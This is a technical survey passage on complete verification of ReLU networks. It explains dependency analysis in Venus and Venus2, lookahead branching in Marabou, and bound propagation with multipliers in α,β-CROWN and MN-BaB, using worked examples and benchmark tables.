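Venus, a verifier from Imperial College London, searches for impossible combinations of phases and passes them to a mixed-integer solver. *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) describes how Venus finds these combinations by comparing neurons in pairs. A newer method, lookahead, tries both phases of one neuron and keeps whatever follows in both cases.

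### Dependencies between two neurons

A dependency between two unstable neurons means that a particular phase of one forces a particular phase of the other. Two neurons have four combinations of phases, and each dependency excludes one of them, so with n unstable neurons a single dependency removes a quarter of the 2ⁿ combinations. Each dependency also implies its contrapositive. If neuron 1 being active forces neuron 2 to be inactive, then neuron 2 being active forces neuron 1 to be inactive.

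Planet already used such links. After each phase decision, it propagated bounds through the network to detect other phases that the decision implied, as *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* describes. Venus instead encodes the link as a constraint, which the solver can use before deciding either phase.

Botoeva and colleagues give an example in which a₁ lies in [0, 2], a₂ lies in [0, 1] and neuron 3, in the next layer, computes z₃ = a₁ − a₂. The range of z₃ is [−1, 2], so neuron 3 is unstable. If neuron 2 is inactive, then a₂ = 0 and z₃ = a₁ ≥ 0, so neuron 3 is active.

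Venus tests all pairs of unstable neurons in consecutive layers like this. An inactive neuron adds nothing to the next layer's sums, so Venus removes its possible contribution from the bounds on those sums. Let u be the neuron's largest output, w its weight in the next neuron's sum, and l′ and u′ the bounds on that sum. If u′ − wu ≤ 0, the next neuron must be inactive too, and if l′ − wu ≥ 0, it must be active. In the example, l′ − wu = −1 + 1 = 0, so the next neuron must be active. Knowing that a neuron is active gives no comparable test, because its output can still be anything from 0 to u.

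Two neurons in the same layer don't feed into each other, but they share inputs. Take x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1] and

z₁ = 4x₁ + x₂ − 2, z₂ = −4x₁ + x₂ − 2.

Both sums have the range [−7, 3]. Venus calculates what values z₁ can take when z₂ = 0. Setting z₂ = 0 gives 4x₁ = x₂ − 2, so z₁ = 2x₂ − 4, which is at most −2. By symmetry, z₂ is at most −2 when z₁ = 0. The possible pairs (z₁, z₂) form a convex region, and a convex region that crosses both axes only on their negative sides can't contain a point where both values are positive, so the two neurons are never active together. Other combinations of signs give the other three kinds of dependency.

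Dependencies can be chained. Let a neuron in the next layer compute

z₃ = a₁ + a₂ − 3.5,

which has the interval bounds [−3.5, 2.5]. Without neuron 1's largest contribution, 3, the upper bound is −0.5, so neuron 3 is inactive whenever neuron 1 is. The same holds for neuron 2. And if neuron 1 is active, neuron 2 is inactive, which again makes neuron 3 inactive. Neuron 3 is thus inactive in every case.

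The subtraction is valid only if the bound comes from interval arithmetic on this one equation. Botoeva and colleagues don't state this condition. If the constant were −2 instead of −3.5, linear expressions in the inputs would give z₃ ≤ 1.6, and by subtracting 3 we would wrongly conclude that neuron 3 is inactive whenever neuron 1 is. At the input x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1, neuron 1 is inactive (a₁ = 0), but a₂ = 3 and neuron 3 is active (z₃ = 1).

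Botoeva and colleagues also claim that dependencies between consecutive layers account for all those between more distant layers, but there are exceptions. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 are in one layer, neuron 3 is in the next, and neuron 4 is in the layer after that. Let a₁ and a₂ vary independently in [0, 2], and let z₃ = a₁ + a₂ − 1 and z₄ = a₃ − 2. Then z₃ lies in [−1, 3] and z₄ in [−2, 1]. If neuron 1 is inactive, z₃ is at most 1 and z₄ is at most −1, so neuron 4 must be inactive. Neuron 3 can still be in either phase, so no chain of dependencies through it leads to this result. Venus probably loses little by missing this dependency, because it recalculates the bounds during the search and can find neuron 4's phase once the solver has made neuron 1 inactive.

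### Dependencies as cuts

Venus's mixed-integer program uses the variables δ from the exact ReLU encoding, with δ = 1 for an active neuron. The dependencies among the three neurons with z₃ = a₁ + a₂ − 3.5 become

δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1, δ₃ ≤ δ₁, δ₃ ≤ δ₂.

These inequalities are cuts, which exclude some of the fractional values that the relaxation allows without excluding any actual solution. Adding them gives δ₃ ≤ ½. Since δ₃ must be a whole number, it can only be 0.

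Venus looks for dependencies during the solver's search, not just before it, since tighter bounds reveal more of them. A dependency that it finds after some phase decisions may be false elsewhere in the search tree, so the cut includes those decisions. For instance, if Venus finds δ₃ ≤ δ₁ after the solver has set δ₇ = 0, it adds

δ₃ ≤ δ₁ + δ₇.

Where δ₇ = 1, this inequality holds automatically and has no effect.

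For a network of k layers with at most s neurons each, one search for dependencies takes on the order of ks² steps. Each cut also makes the solver's linear programs larger. In the team's test on digit images, Venus was fastest when it ran the analysis at roughly one in every 4,000 to 7,000 points where the solver allowed it.

Venus can also split the input region before it calls the solver. It halves the input range that settles the largest share of neurons, averaged over the two halves, and stops when the expected benefit no longer justifies another split. Smaller regions have tighter bounds, which can reveal more dependencies.

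### With and without dependencies

The team tested these components separately on 100 images, using a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 512 neurons and allowing each pixel to change by 0.05. "Ideal cuts" are inequalities from earlier work that tighten the relaxation of a single neuron. The average time covers only the images that every configuration solved, while the total time includes up to an hour for each unsolved image.

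| Configuration | Solved | Average seconds | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program only | 98 | 38.2 | 13,555 |
| With dependencies between layers | 99 | 30.1 | 8,561 |
| With dependencies within layers | 98 | 33.0 | 10,427 |
| With both kinds of dependency | 98 | 25.8 | 9,729 |
| With input splitting and ideal cuts | 100 | 36.8 | 8,278 |
| With everything | 100 | 26.5 | 5,953 |

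Using both kinds of dependency shortened the average time by about a third but didn't increase the number of images solved. The two difficult images needed the ideal cuts. Adding dependencies to input splitting and ideal cuts still reduced the average time by 28%, so the methods complement each other.

Venus took less than a quarter of NSVerify's total time on these images and about an eighth on 100 CIFAR-10 images. NSVerify uses a plain mixed-integer program. Marabou solved none of the 200 image queries, but the team ran it with the settings from Marabou's 2019 paper, which had tested it on ACAS Xu. Venus also solved the most ACAS Xu queries, 170 of 172, but with the dependency analysis switched off, so that result is due to input splitting and the other parts of the verifier.

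### Choosing splits by their consequences

Venus lets the mixed-integer solver choose the phase splits. In *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2021) use dependencies to choose them in a new version, Venus2.

Venus2 builds a graph with two nodes for every unstable neuron, one for each phase, and an arrow for every dependency. It follows the arrows from a phase to find all the phases that phase forces. If these include both phases of some neuron, the starting phase is impossible and Venus2 discards that subproblem. Otherwise, it counts the phases forced on both sides of each possible split and splits the neuron with the highest total. It then fixes the forced phases in each half, which leaves fewer δ variables for the solver.

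Building the graph takes time, so Venus2 uses each graph for several splits. It also starts splitting only after the solver has explored between 500 and 10,000 nodes, depending on the network, so that the solver can finish easy queries first.

Venus2 solved all 336 queries in a test on ACAS Xu and three digit classifiers, each with a 30-minute limit. The runner-up, nnenum, solved 293, and the original Venus solved 275. Venus2's advantage was greatest on a classifier with six layers of 256 neurons and changes of up to 0.05 per pixel:

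| Verifier | Solved, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Venus | 3 |
| Venus2, random choice of neuron | 18 |
| Venus2, new graph for every split | 17 |
| Venus2 | 25 |

Random splits alone accounted for most of the improvement over Venus, and choosing splits by dependency count solved seven more queries. Reusing the graph was just as important, even though an old graph may no longer identify the best neuron to split. The preparation was less worthwhile on easier queries, and nnenum and VeriNet, another verifier, solved more digit queries than Venus2 within the first 100 seconds.

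### Lookahead: trying both phases

A verifier can also find what a neuron's phase implies by assuming that phase and running its usual bound propagation. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the verifier does this for both phases of a neuron and then merges the results. For every other neuron, it keeps the smaller of the two lower bounds and the larger of the two upper bounds. Every input belongs to at least one of the two cases, so the merged bounds hold for all inputs.

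In the earlier network, z₁ = 4x₁ + x₂ − 2, z₂ = −4x₁ + x₂ − 2 and z₃ = a₁ + a₂ − 3.5. The upper lines of the triangles are a₁ ≤ 0.3(z₁ + 7) and a₂ ≤ 0.3(z₂ + 7). Substituting for z₁ and z₂ gives a₁ + a₂ ≤ 0.6x₂ + 3 ≤ 3.6, so z₃ ≤ 0.1 and neuron 3 narrowly remains unstable.

If neuron 1 is active, then 4x₁ ≥ 2 − x₂ ≥ 1, so x₁ ≥ 0.25. This tighter input bound gives z₂ ≤ −1 + 1 − 2 = −2, so neuron 2 is inactive. If neuron 1 is inactive, neuron 2 remains unstable, but a₁ is 0.

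| Assumption | a₁ | a₂ | Upper bound on z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | [0, 3] | [0, 3] | 0.1 |
| Neuron 1 active | [0, 3] | 0 | −0.5 |
| Neuron 1 inactive | 0 | [0, 3] | −0.5 |
| Merged | [0, 3] | [0, 3] | −0.5 |

The merged bound shows that neuron 3 is inactive without determining the phase of neuron 1 or neuron 2. The step from z₁ ≥ 0 to x₁ ≥ 0.25 uses a single equation, while the bounds on z₃ come from propagating bounds through the layers.

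The main purpose of lookahead is to choose better splits. After trying one split, the verifier tries a second inside each half, evaluates the results and restores its original state. Marabou counts how many neurons become settled. If a and b are the counts in the two halves, the score is

ab/(a + b + 1),

which favours balanced splits. Nine settled neurons on one side and one on the other give a score of about 0.8, while five on each side give 2.3.

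Because every trial takes time, Marabou uses lookahead only in the top five levels of the search tree and only on ten candidate neurons. The candidates are meant to be the neurons whose phase is most uncertain. But if Marabou picked the highest scores, as Davis and colleagues describe, the published formula, max(u/l, l/u), would favor the neurons whose phase is least uncertain. Bounds of −1 and 1 give a score of −1, while the lopsided bounds −1 and 9 give about −0.11.

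### A large gain on one benchmark

Davis and colleagues added lookahead to two of Marabou's rules for choosing splits. One rule, BaBSR, estimates how much a split would improve the output bound, and the other uses the effects that DeepSoI has recorded. The table gives the number of queries that Marabou solved within 30 minutes. NAP contains properties defined by patterns of neuron phases, and NN4Sys contains networks for use in computer systems.

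| | Queries | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | DeepSoI rule | DeepSoI rule with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| Digits, 20 layers of 20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| Digits, 2 layers of 256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| Digits, 4 layers of 256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| Digits, 6 layers of 256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |
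| *All* | *2,355* | *1,192* | *1,228* | *1,174* | *1,201* |

The abstract's claim of "up to 57% more solved instances" refers to the increase from 30 to 47 on NAP. Over all the queries, lookahead solved 3% more with BaBSR and 2% more with the other rule. On the three larger digit classifiers, the change ranged from three fewer solved queries to six more.

The NAP result is also sensitive to the settings. In one series of tests, the team varied a "depth" parameter, which appears to be the number of tree levels that use lookahead. Marabou solved 47 queries at depth 5, but only 36 at depth 4 or 6. Some of the gain may therefore come from a few lucky early splits.

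Phase fixing contributed nothing to the 57%, because Marabou solved 47 NAP queries with or without it. It did help on NN4Sys, where the average time was 127 seconds with ordinary BaBSR, 148 seconds with lookahead alone, and 115 seconds with lookahead and phase fixing. Lookahead chose better splits, but on this benchmark it saved time overall only when Marabou also kept the phases it had discovered.

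The team also tested lookahead in α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN with branch and bound on a GPU. This verifier already tries single splits on a shortlist of neurons before each decision, so the experiment measured the benefit of looking one level further in the first five rounds. With lookahead, the verifier solved 619 of 1,072 queries, up from 617, and the average time fell by 4% to 22%, depending on the network.

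### Sound bounds can still get looser

Davis and colleagues left phase fixing out of α,β-CROWN. They write that it "is not sound" with α-CROWN, because tighter bounds on a neuron can lead to looser bounds later in the network. They are right about the looser bounds, but that doesn't make phase fixing unsound.

Tightening the bounds on a neuron's input can loosen a bound that DeepPoly proves. Let q = a − z for a single ReLU with input z ∈ [−1, 1.1] and output a. DeepPoly chooses the lower line with the smaller relaxation area, here a ≥ z, and proves that q ≥ 0. Suppose the verifier then derives z ≤ 0.9. The other line, a ≥ 0, now has the smaller area, so DeepPoly proves only that q ≥ −z ≥ −0.9. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) points out the same jump in DeepPoly's results after minor changes to the bounds.

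Both bounds on q are true. DeepPoly and CROWN are sound but not monotone, which means tighter starting bounds can make their results looser. As *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes it, CROWN's bound requires only that the starting bounds contain every possible value of the neurons.

Merging the bounds from the two cases is valid as long as each bound is sound. If propagation proves z₃ ≤ −0.5 in both cases, no input in the current subproblem can make neuron 3 active, however loose the other bounds are. A loose bound in one case may leave a phase undecided that a tighter bound would have settled, but it can't make the verifier settle a phase incorrectly.

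The objection does apply to another claim in the theorem on phase fixing, that the merged bounds are at least as tight as the original ones. Without monotonicity, this claim can fail. A verifier should therefore intersect the two sets of bounds, keeping the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound for each neuron. Both sets are valid, so their intersection is too. Even then, a newly settled phase can change the lines in the next propagation and make the output bound worse. The verifier can guard against this by also keeping the earlier output bound, or by retrying the earlier slopes, which remain valid.

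If non-monotone propagation ruled out phase fixing, it would do so in Marabou as well, so the objection doesn't distinguish the two verifiers. Marabou's default propagation is DeepPoly, which LeCates and Wu treat as equivalent to CROWN, and Salman and colleagues note that both methods adapt the slope to the neuron's bounds.

### An implication graph in both verifiers

Two members of the lookahead team soon used merged bounds in α,β-CROWN. Davis and Wu (2026) prove in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* that the merged bounds are valid for any sound propagation method.

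Their method tries both phases of every unstable neuron before the search begins. To save time, Marabou runs DeepPoly once for each phase and adds a simplex check of at most 400 pivots, while α,β-CROWN runs a single α-CROWN pass with slopes already calculated. If one phase is impossible, the verifier fixes the neuron in the other. If a phase forces other neurons into particular phases, the verifier records the implications in a graph like Venus2's. Each trial propagates bounds through the whole network, so it can also find links between distant layers that Venus's pairwise tests miss.

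At each node of the search tree, a SAT solver (a program for true-or-false formulas) combines the recorded implications with the phases chosen so far. If these conflict, the verifier discards the node without calculating any bounds. If they imply further phases, it fixes those. The verifier also uses the graph to shorten conflict clauses, which are learned statements that certain phases cannot occur together.

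The verifier repeats the trials after it has fixed more phases for the whole query, but only when no split is active, so the new implications hold throughout the search tree. Venus's cuts also hold throughout the tree, because Venus includes the current decisions in each cut.

Davis and Wu compared the method with versions of both verifiers that already learned from failed combinations of phases. The gains were mainly in UNSAT answers:

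| Verifier and benchmark | UNSAT before | UNSAT with the new method | Share of time spent on trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 99 | 124 | 2.6% |
| Marabou, digits | 102 | 137 | 19.2% |
| Marabou, sentence classifiers | 242 | 266 | under 0.1% |
| α,β-CROWN, three CIFAR networks | 274 | 279 | 0.2–2.0% |
| α,β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131 | 135 | 6.0% |

On the sentence classifiers, Marabou also found 21 fewer counterexamples, so it solved only three more queries overall. Davis and Wu attribute the drop to the changed search order, which can delay reaching the subproblem that contains a counterexample. α,β-CROWN found all its counterexamples with an attack before the search, so the new method couldn't affect them.

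Merged bounds were useful in α,β-CROWN even though its propagation is non-monotone. The number of tightened bounds was 25% to 35% of the number of neurons tried. In Marabou, each neuron tried led to about four tighter bounds on ACAS Xu and three on the digit classifiers, but almost none on the sentence classifiers. The additional UNSAT answers on the sentence classifiers probably came from the shortened conflict clauses, since contradictions in the graph removed only about 1% of the nodes checked. Davis and Wu didn't run the verifiers with individual components switched off, so we don't know how much merged bounds contributed to the other gains.

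## α,β-CROWN: case splits inside bound propagation

α,β-CROWN is a verifier that runs branch and bound on a GPU and bounds its subproblems by backward substitution instead of linear programming. The name refers to two sets of numbers that it tunes. The α values are the slopes of the neurons' lower lines, which Luna tunes too. The β values belong to the case splits. A split is a constraint on a single neuron, z ≤ 0 or z ≥ 0, and β sets the weight of that constraint when the verifier bounds the output of the whole network.

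### What plain bound propagation loses at a split

After a case split, backward substitution no longer has to relax the chosen neuron, because a = 0 in one half and a = z in the other. The split also restricts the inputs, so the inactive half contains only those with z ≤ 0. DeepPoly and CROWN do not use this restriction, because their last step minimises a linear function over the entire input region, including inputs that belong to the other half.

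Suppose that x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], that the verifier has made the neuron with z = x₁ + x₂ inactive, and that backward substitution gives this bound on the output f:

f ≥ 1.5 − 2x₁ − x₂.

Over the whole box, the right-hand side has a minimum of −1.5, at x₁ = x₂ = 1, so it doesn't prove that f is positive. But z = 2 at that input, so the input is outside the subproblem.

The constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 doesn't tighten the range of either input. Since x₂ can be −1, the constraint only gives x₁ ≤ 1, which is already its upper bound, and the same holds for x₂. The constraint cuts the box diagonally in half, leaving a triangle that two separate ranges can't describe. A linear program that includes the constraint finds the true minimum of the right-hand side, which is 0.5 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1.

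(*Beta-CROWN* uses a different illustration, a neuron with pre-activation x + y and a split that requires x − y ≥ 0. Bound propagation gives the range [−2, 2] with or without the split. But that range is exact in both cases, since x = y = 1 and x = y = −1 satisfy the split, so nothing is lost there.)

### A multiplier for each split

β-CROWN, the bounding method inside α,β-CROWN, gets the same 0.5 without a linear program. Every input in the subproblem has z ≤ 0, so βz ≤ 0 for any β ≥ 0. Adding βz to the right-hand side can only lower it, and any lower bound on the sum is therefore also a lower bound on f:

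f ≥ 1.5 − 2x₁ − x₂ + β(x₁ + x₂) = 1.5 − (2 − β)x₁ − (1 − β)x₂.

When β = 1, the x₂ terms cancel, leaving f ≥ 1.5 − x₁ ≥ 0.5, which proves the subproblem. In the active half, where z ≥ 0, the method subtracts βz instead. β is a Lagrange multiplier.

| β | Linear lower bound on f | Minimising input | z at that input | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 − 2x₁ − x₂ | (1, 1) | 2 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | (1, 1) | 2 | −0.5 |
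| 1.5 | 1.5 − 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 + x₁ + 2x₂ | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1.5 |

The fourth column also gives the rate at which the bound changes with β. At β = 0, the minimising input violates the split by 2, so the bound rises by 2 for each unit of β. Gradient ascent increases β until the minimising input no longer violates the split. The verifier doesn't need to find the best β, because every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, and here any β between 0.75 and 2.25 is enough for the proof.

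In a deeper network, the method adds the multipliers layer by layer. When backward substitution reaches a split neuron, the neuron's post-activation has some coefficient c. If the neuron is inactive, its post-activation drops out, and its pre-activation z gets the coefficient β. If it is active, z gets c − β. The method then replaces z by its weighted sum and continues towards the input. This adds one number per split neuron, so a pass takes about as long as in CROWN. If every β is zero, the result is the same as CROWN's. The extra terms also change the coefficients of earlier neurons, which can change whether the method uses a neuron's upper or lower line.

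### Tuning α and β together

The α half of the method came first. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, used gradient steps to choose the slopes during branch and bound. A small network with one input x in [−1, 1] shows the effect:

z₁ = x, z₂ = 0.5 − x, y = a₁ + a₂ − 0.25.

The property is y > 0. DeepPoly's area rule chooses a₂ ≥ z₂ for the second neuron but has no preference for the first, whose bounds are −1 and 1. With the line a₁ ≥ αx, the bound is

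y ≥ αx + 0.5 − x − 0.25 = 0.25 − (1 − α)x ≥ α − 0.75.

At α = 0 this is −0.75, and at α = 1 it is 0.25, which proves the property without a split.

β-CROWN tunes both sets at once, typically for 20 steps. After each step it moves any α outside [0, 1] and any negative β back to the nearest permitted value. The result is valid whenever it stops.

*Beta-CROWN* proves that if the bounds l and u of the hidden neurons stay fixed and α and β are optimal, the bound equals the optimum of the linear program that contains the triangle relaxations and all the split constraints. The proof shows that β-CROWN computes the objective of that program's dual, with the β values as the dual variables of the splits. Twenty gradient steps may not reach the optimal α and β, so in practice the bound can be somewhat looser.

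The tuned bound can be tighter than a linear program's because the verifier can also tune the hidden neurons' bounds. These come from backward substitution too, so they depend on adjustable slopes and multipliers. A linear program can't tune them, because its triangle constraints contain the bounds l and u, and treating these as variables would make the program non-linear. In a test by Xu and colleagues, the tuned bound soon became tighter than the bound from a linear program that used the initial hidden-layer bounds. A second linear program, which used the improved hidden-layer bounds, gave a slightly tighter bound than the tuned one.

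If every hidden neuron's bounds had their own slopes and multipliers, a network of L layers with d neurons each would have on the order of L²d² variables to tune. β-CROWN shares the slopes and multipliers among the neurons of a layer, which reduces this to the order of L²d.

### Splits that contradict each other

Without β, branch and bound can fail to finish even after it has split every neuron. In the one-input network, for example, the subproblem in which both neurons are inactive requires x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5, so no input belongs to it. α-CROWN sets a₁ = a₂ = 0, gets y = −0.25, and has nothing left to relax or split. It can't prove the subproblem, and there is no counterexample to find because the property holds for every input.

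Xu and colleagues proved that this makes branch and bound with α-CROWN alone incomplete, but that it becomes complete if a linear program checks every fully split subproblem for contradictions. Linear programs are slow, so in the experiments their verifier used them only once its list of open subproblems had reached 12,000. When a linear program settled a subproblem, the verifier tried the parent next, because settling the parent removes every subproblem below it.

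With multipliers, the contradiction shows up in the bound. Giving both splits the same β yields

y ≥ −0.25 + βx + β(0.5 − x) = −0.25 + 0.5β,

which is positive for β > 0.5 and grows without limit. By the duality theory of linear programs, an unlimited bound means that the constraints have no solution. The verifier needs no special test for this, because it discards any subproblem whose bound is positive.

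A few gradient steps can miss a contradiction. The answer is still sound, because the search just continues below a subproblem it could have dropped. *Beta-CROWN* bases its completeness argument on the case where every unstable neuron has been split. No slopes remain in that case, and the bound is concave in β, so gradient ascent with a suitable step size reaches the optimum. Most runs finish or time out long before they get that far.

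### Thousands of subproblems at once

Backward substitution is mostly matrix multiplication, which a GPU can do for many subproblems at once. The verifier takes a batch of open subproblems, chooses a neuron to split in each, and bounds all the halves together. It also runs the network on the input that minimises each linear bound. If the output is zero or less, the query is SAT, even if that input violates the subproblem's splits, because it still lies in the original input region.

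At the start there is only one subproblem, so Xu and colleagues split it on several neurons at once, which adds several levels to the tree. The verifier must then choose all these neurons before computing the effect of the first split.

The β-CROWN experiments used a single GPU with 24 GB of memory. Batches ranged from 4,096 subproblems for some small image classifiers to 8 for a residual network, so the advantage of batching shrinks as networks grow.

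Linear-programming solvers usually run on the CPU. When a verifier processes thousands of subproblems in parallel on the GPU, waiting for an exact solution to each would take too long. Li, Song and Li (2026) rejected these solvers for that reason, even for the smaller task of choosing splits, in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*.

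### Whether to update the hidden layers

Every split can tighten the bounds of other hidden neurons, but finding the new bounds takes a separate backward pass for each of them. The two neurons from the section on Venus show what is at stake:

z₁ = 4x₁ + x₂ − 2, z₂ = −4x₁ + x₂ − 2, y = 3.5 − a₁ − a₂,

with both inputs in [−1, 1] and the property y > 0. Both pre-activations range over [−7, 3], and backward substitution gives y ≥ −0.1. Splitting on neuron 1 settles the inactive half, where y ≥ 0.5.

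In the active half, neuron 2 still has its old upper line, a₂ ≤ 0.3(z₂ + 7), so

y ≥ 3.5 − z₁ − 0.3(z₂ + 7) = 4 − 2.8x₁ − 1.3x₂ ≥ −0.1.

The minimising input is (1, 1), where z₁ = 3. This input already satisfies the split, so a multiplier can't improve the bound, and the verifier has to split on neuron 2 as well.

It can avoid this second split by bounding z₂ again. Since z₁ ≥ 0 in this half, z₂ ≤ z₂ + z₁ = 2x₂ − 4 ≤ −2. Neuron 2 is therefore inactive, and y = 3.5 − z₁ ≥ 0.5. (The formula in *Beta-CROWN* applies only the splits of earlier layers when it bounds a hidden neuron, but the argument also works within a layer.)

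One extra pass avoids a split here, but a real network may need thousands of passes. The β-CROWN paper reports that this was too slow for the networks it tested. Its verifier computes the hidden-layer bounds once, before the first split, and afterwards updates only the bound of the neuron it has just split. This loosens the output bounds, but the search processes so many more subproblems that most queries finish sooner.

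By contrast, Marabou 2.0 runs DeepPoly over the whole network at every new search state. Shmuel and Katz say that tightening after each split is meant to limit the growth of the search tree. This probably suits Marabou better, because it solves linear programs at each state and can't make up for a larger tree by processing thousands of states at once. Clip-and-Verify, a later extension of α,β-CROWN, is a compromise: it tightens hidden-layer bounds during the search with a method that takes little computation.

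### Results in 2021

*Beta-CROWN* reports times for 100 robustness queries on each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a one-hour limit. Each entry gives the average time in seconds and the share of queries that timed out. To choose a split, the FSB rule computes bounds for BaBSR's best few candidates and compares them.

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 (36%) | 2,871 (49%) | 2,751 (39%) |
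| ERAN | 806 (5%) | 632 (9%) | 546 (0%) |
| α-CROWN with occasional linear programs, BaBSR | 695 (17%) | 496 (9%) | 106 (1%) |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 (6%) | 118 (3%) | 6.1 (0%) |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 (3%) | 78 (2%) | 5.7 (0%) |

The verifiers in the first and fourth rows use the same splitting rule but compute bounds differently. On the Base network, the verifier with linear programs handled one branch every 2.3 seconds on average, while β-CROWN handled about 2,250 branches per second. The paper claims a speed-up of up to three orders of magnitude. The averages in the table differ by a factor of 20 to 480, but they don't include the full time the slowest runs would have taken, because runs were stopped after one hour.

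It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the multipliers. On the Deep network, β-CROWN with BaBSR needed an average of 205 branches, compared with 2,455 for α-CROWN, as one would expect if the splits now tighten the bounds. On the Base network, it explored more branches than α-CROWN but was still three times as fast, so part of the improvement must come from processing branches faster. The team also took the other verifiers' times from earlier publications and the 2020 competition instead of running every verifier on one machine.

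### Stopping early

At any moment, the lowest bound among the open subproblems is a valid lower bound for the whole query, since the verifier has already proved the discarded ones positive. Branch and bound can therefore stop after a few minutes and return this bound, so the same code can serve as either a complete or an incomplete verifier.

The β-CROWN paper compares this incomplete version with ERAN's methods on networks that kPoly had already been tested on. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 images that each method verified. The last column is an upper limit on these figures, the percentage of images for which an attack found no counterexample.

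| Network | DeepPoly | kPoly | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 16.0 | 44.1 | 51.0 | 69.9 | 84.2 |
| Digits, 8 hidden layers of 200 neurons | 25.9 | 50.6 | 62.4 | 73.5 | 91.1 |
| Digits, small convolutional | 15.8 | 34.7 | 59.8 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Digits, large convolutional | 71.1 | 73.6 | 77.5 | 79.3 | 80.4 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 42.1 | 45.9 | 48.3 | 51.6 | 55.0 |
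| CIFAR-10, residual | 24.1 | 24.5 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

Unlike kPoly and PRIMA, β-CROWN relaxes each neuron separately, so Salman and colleagues' limit applies within every subproblem. The search as a whole can get past this limit because each split removes one neuron's relaxation error completely. On the small convolutional network, β-CROWN came within half a percentage point of the upper limit and took 7 seconds per image, compared with 42 for PRIMA and 477 for kPoly.

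The results in the first two rows are partly due to a mixed-integer solver. For these small, fully connected networks, the team spent 80% of the time budget using the solver to tighten some of the hidden-layer bounds before the search began, much as RefineZono does. So when hidden-layer bounds are very loose, tightening them once before the search can still be worth the time.

*Beta-CROWN* also compares the method with SDP-FO, which uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation that can give tighter relaxations than linear constraints. On one digit classifier, β-CROWN verified 70.5% of the images in an average of 21 seconds each, while SDP-FO verified 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image.

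### MN-BaB: joint constraints in every subproblem

Fast splitting works less well on large networks that weren't trained to be easy to verify. These networks have so many unstable neurons that splitting one hardly changes the output bound. MN-BaB, the verifier in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), therefore adds PRIMA's multi-neuron constraints when it computes bounds for each subproblem. Like β-CROWN, it incorporates constraints through multipliers, with one γ ≥ 0 for each multi-neuron constraint.

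The diamond example from the section on ERAN shows how this works. Its neurons are z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, with inputs in [−1, 1] and the joint constraint

2a₁ + 2a₂ − z₁ − z₂ − 2 ≤ 0.

Let the output be f = 4.5 − a₁ − 2a₂. The triangles' upper lines give f ≥ 1.5 − 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≥ −0.5, which proves nothing. The left-hand side of the joint constraint is never positive, so MN-BaB can add γ times that expression to f and still get a valid lower bound. With γ = ½, the a₁ terms cancel:

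f ≥ 3.5 − a₂ − ½(z₁ + z₂) = 3.5 − a₂ − x₁.

Only a₂ still needs its upper line, and the bound becomes 2.5 − 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≥ 0.5. This proves f is positive without a split.

At each layer, MN-BaB first adds the joint constraints, then replaces each post-activation by one of its lines, and finally adds the split constraints. It tunes α, β and γ together by gradient ascent on a GPU. MN-BaB keeps the joint constraints available after every split, whereas Shmuel and Katz's extension of Marabou passes only the resulting intervals to the search.

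The γ values also help choose the next split. A positive γ after tuning means the constraint is tightening the bound. MN-BaB scores each neuron by multiplying the absolute value of each of its coefficients in the joint constraints by that constraint's γ, then adding the results. In the example, neuron 1 has coefficients of 2 for a₁ and −1 for z₁, so with γ = ½ its score is 1 + ½ = 1.5. Rules such as BaBSR ignore the joint constraints, so they may misjudge which split would help. A second rule, which other verifiers can also use, adjusts each split's expected improvement for the computation it will need.

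MN-BaB's developers report that it raised certified accuracy by up to 28% over earlier verifiers on challenging networks. Its bounds take longer to compute than β-CROWN's, so the method saves time overall when each split it avoids would have led to a large subtree.

### α,β-CROWN since 2021

α,β-CROWN won the verification competition in 2021, and Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, name it as the winner in 2024 too. By then the verifier could add general cuts to bound propagation with further multipliers, including cuts that it derives from subproblems it has already proved. *Beta-CROWN* had described the networks within reach as relatively small. Zhou and colleagues report solving queries on much larger classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

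Recent work by Li and colleagues has also changed how the verifier chooses splits. Their rule starts from the input that minimises the linear bound. If the bound there is negative but the network's actual output is positive, some relaxation must be too loose at that input. The rule measures the gap between each neuron's bounding line and its exact value at that input, and combines this gap with the neuron's influence on the output bound.

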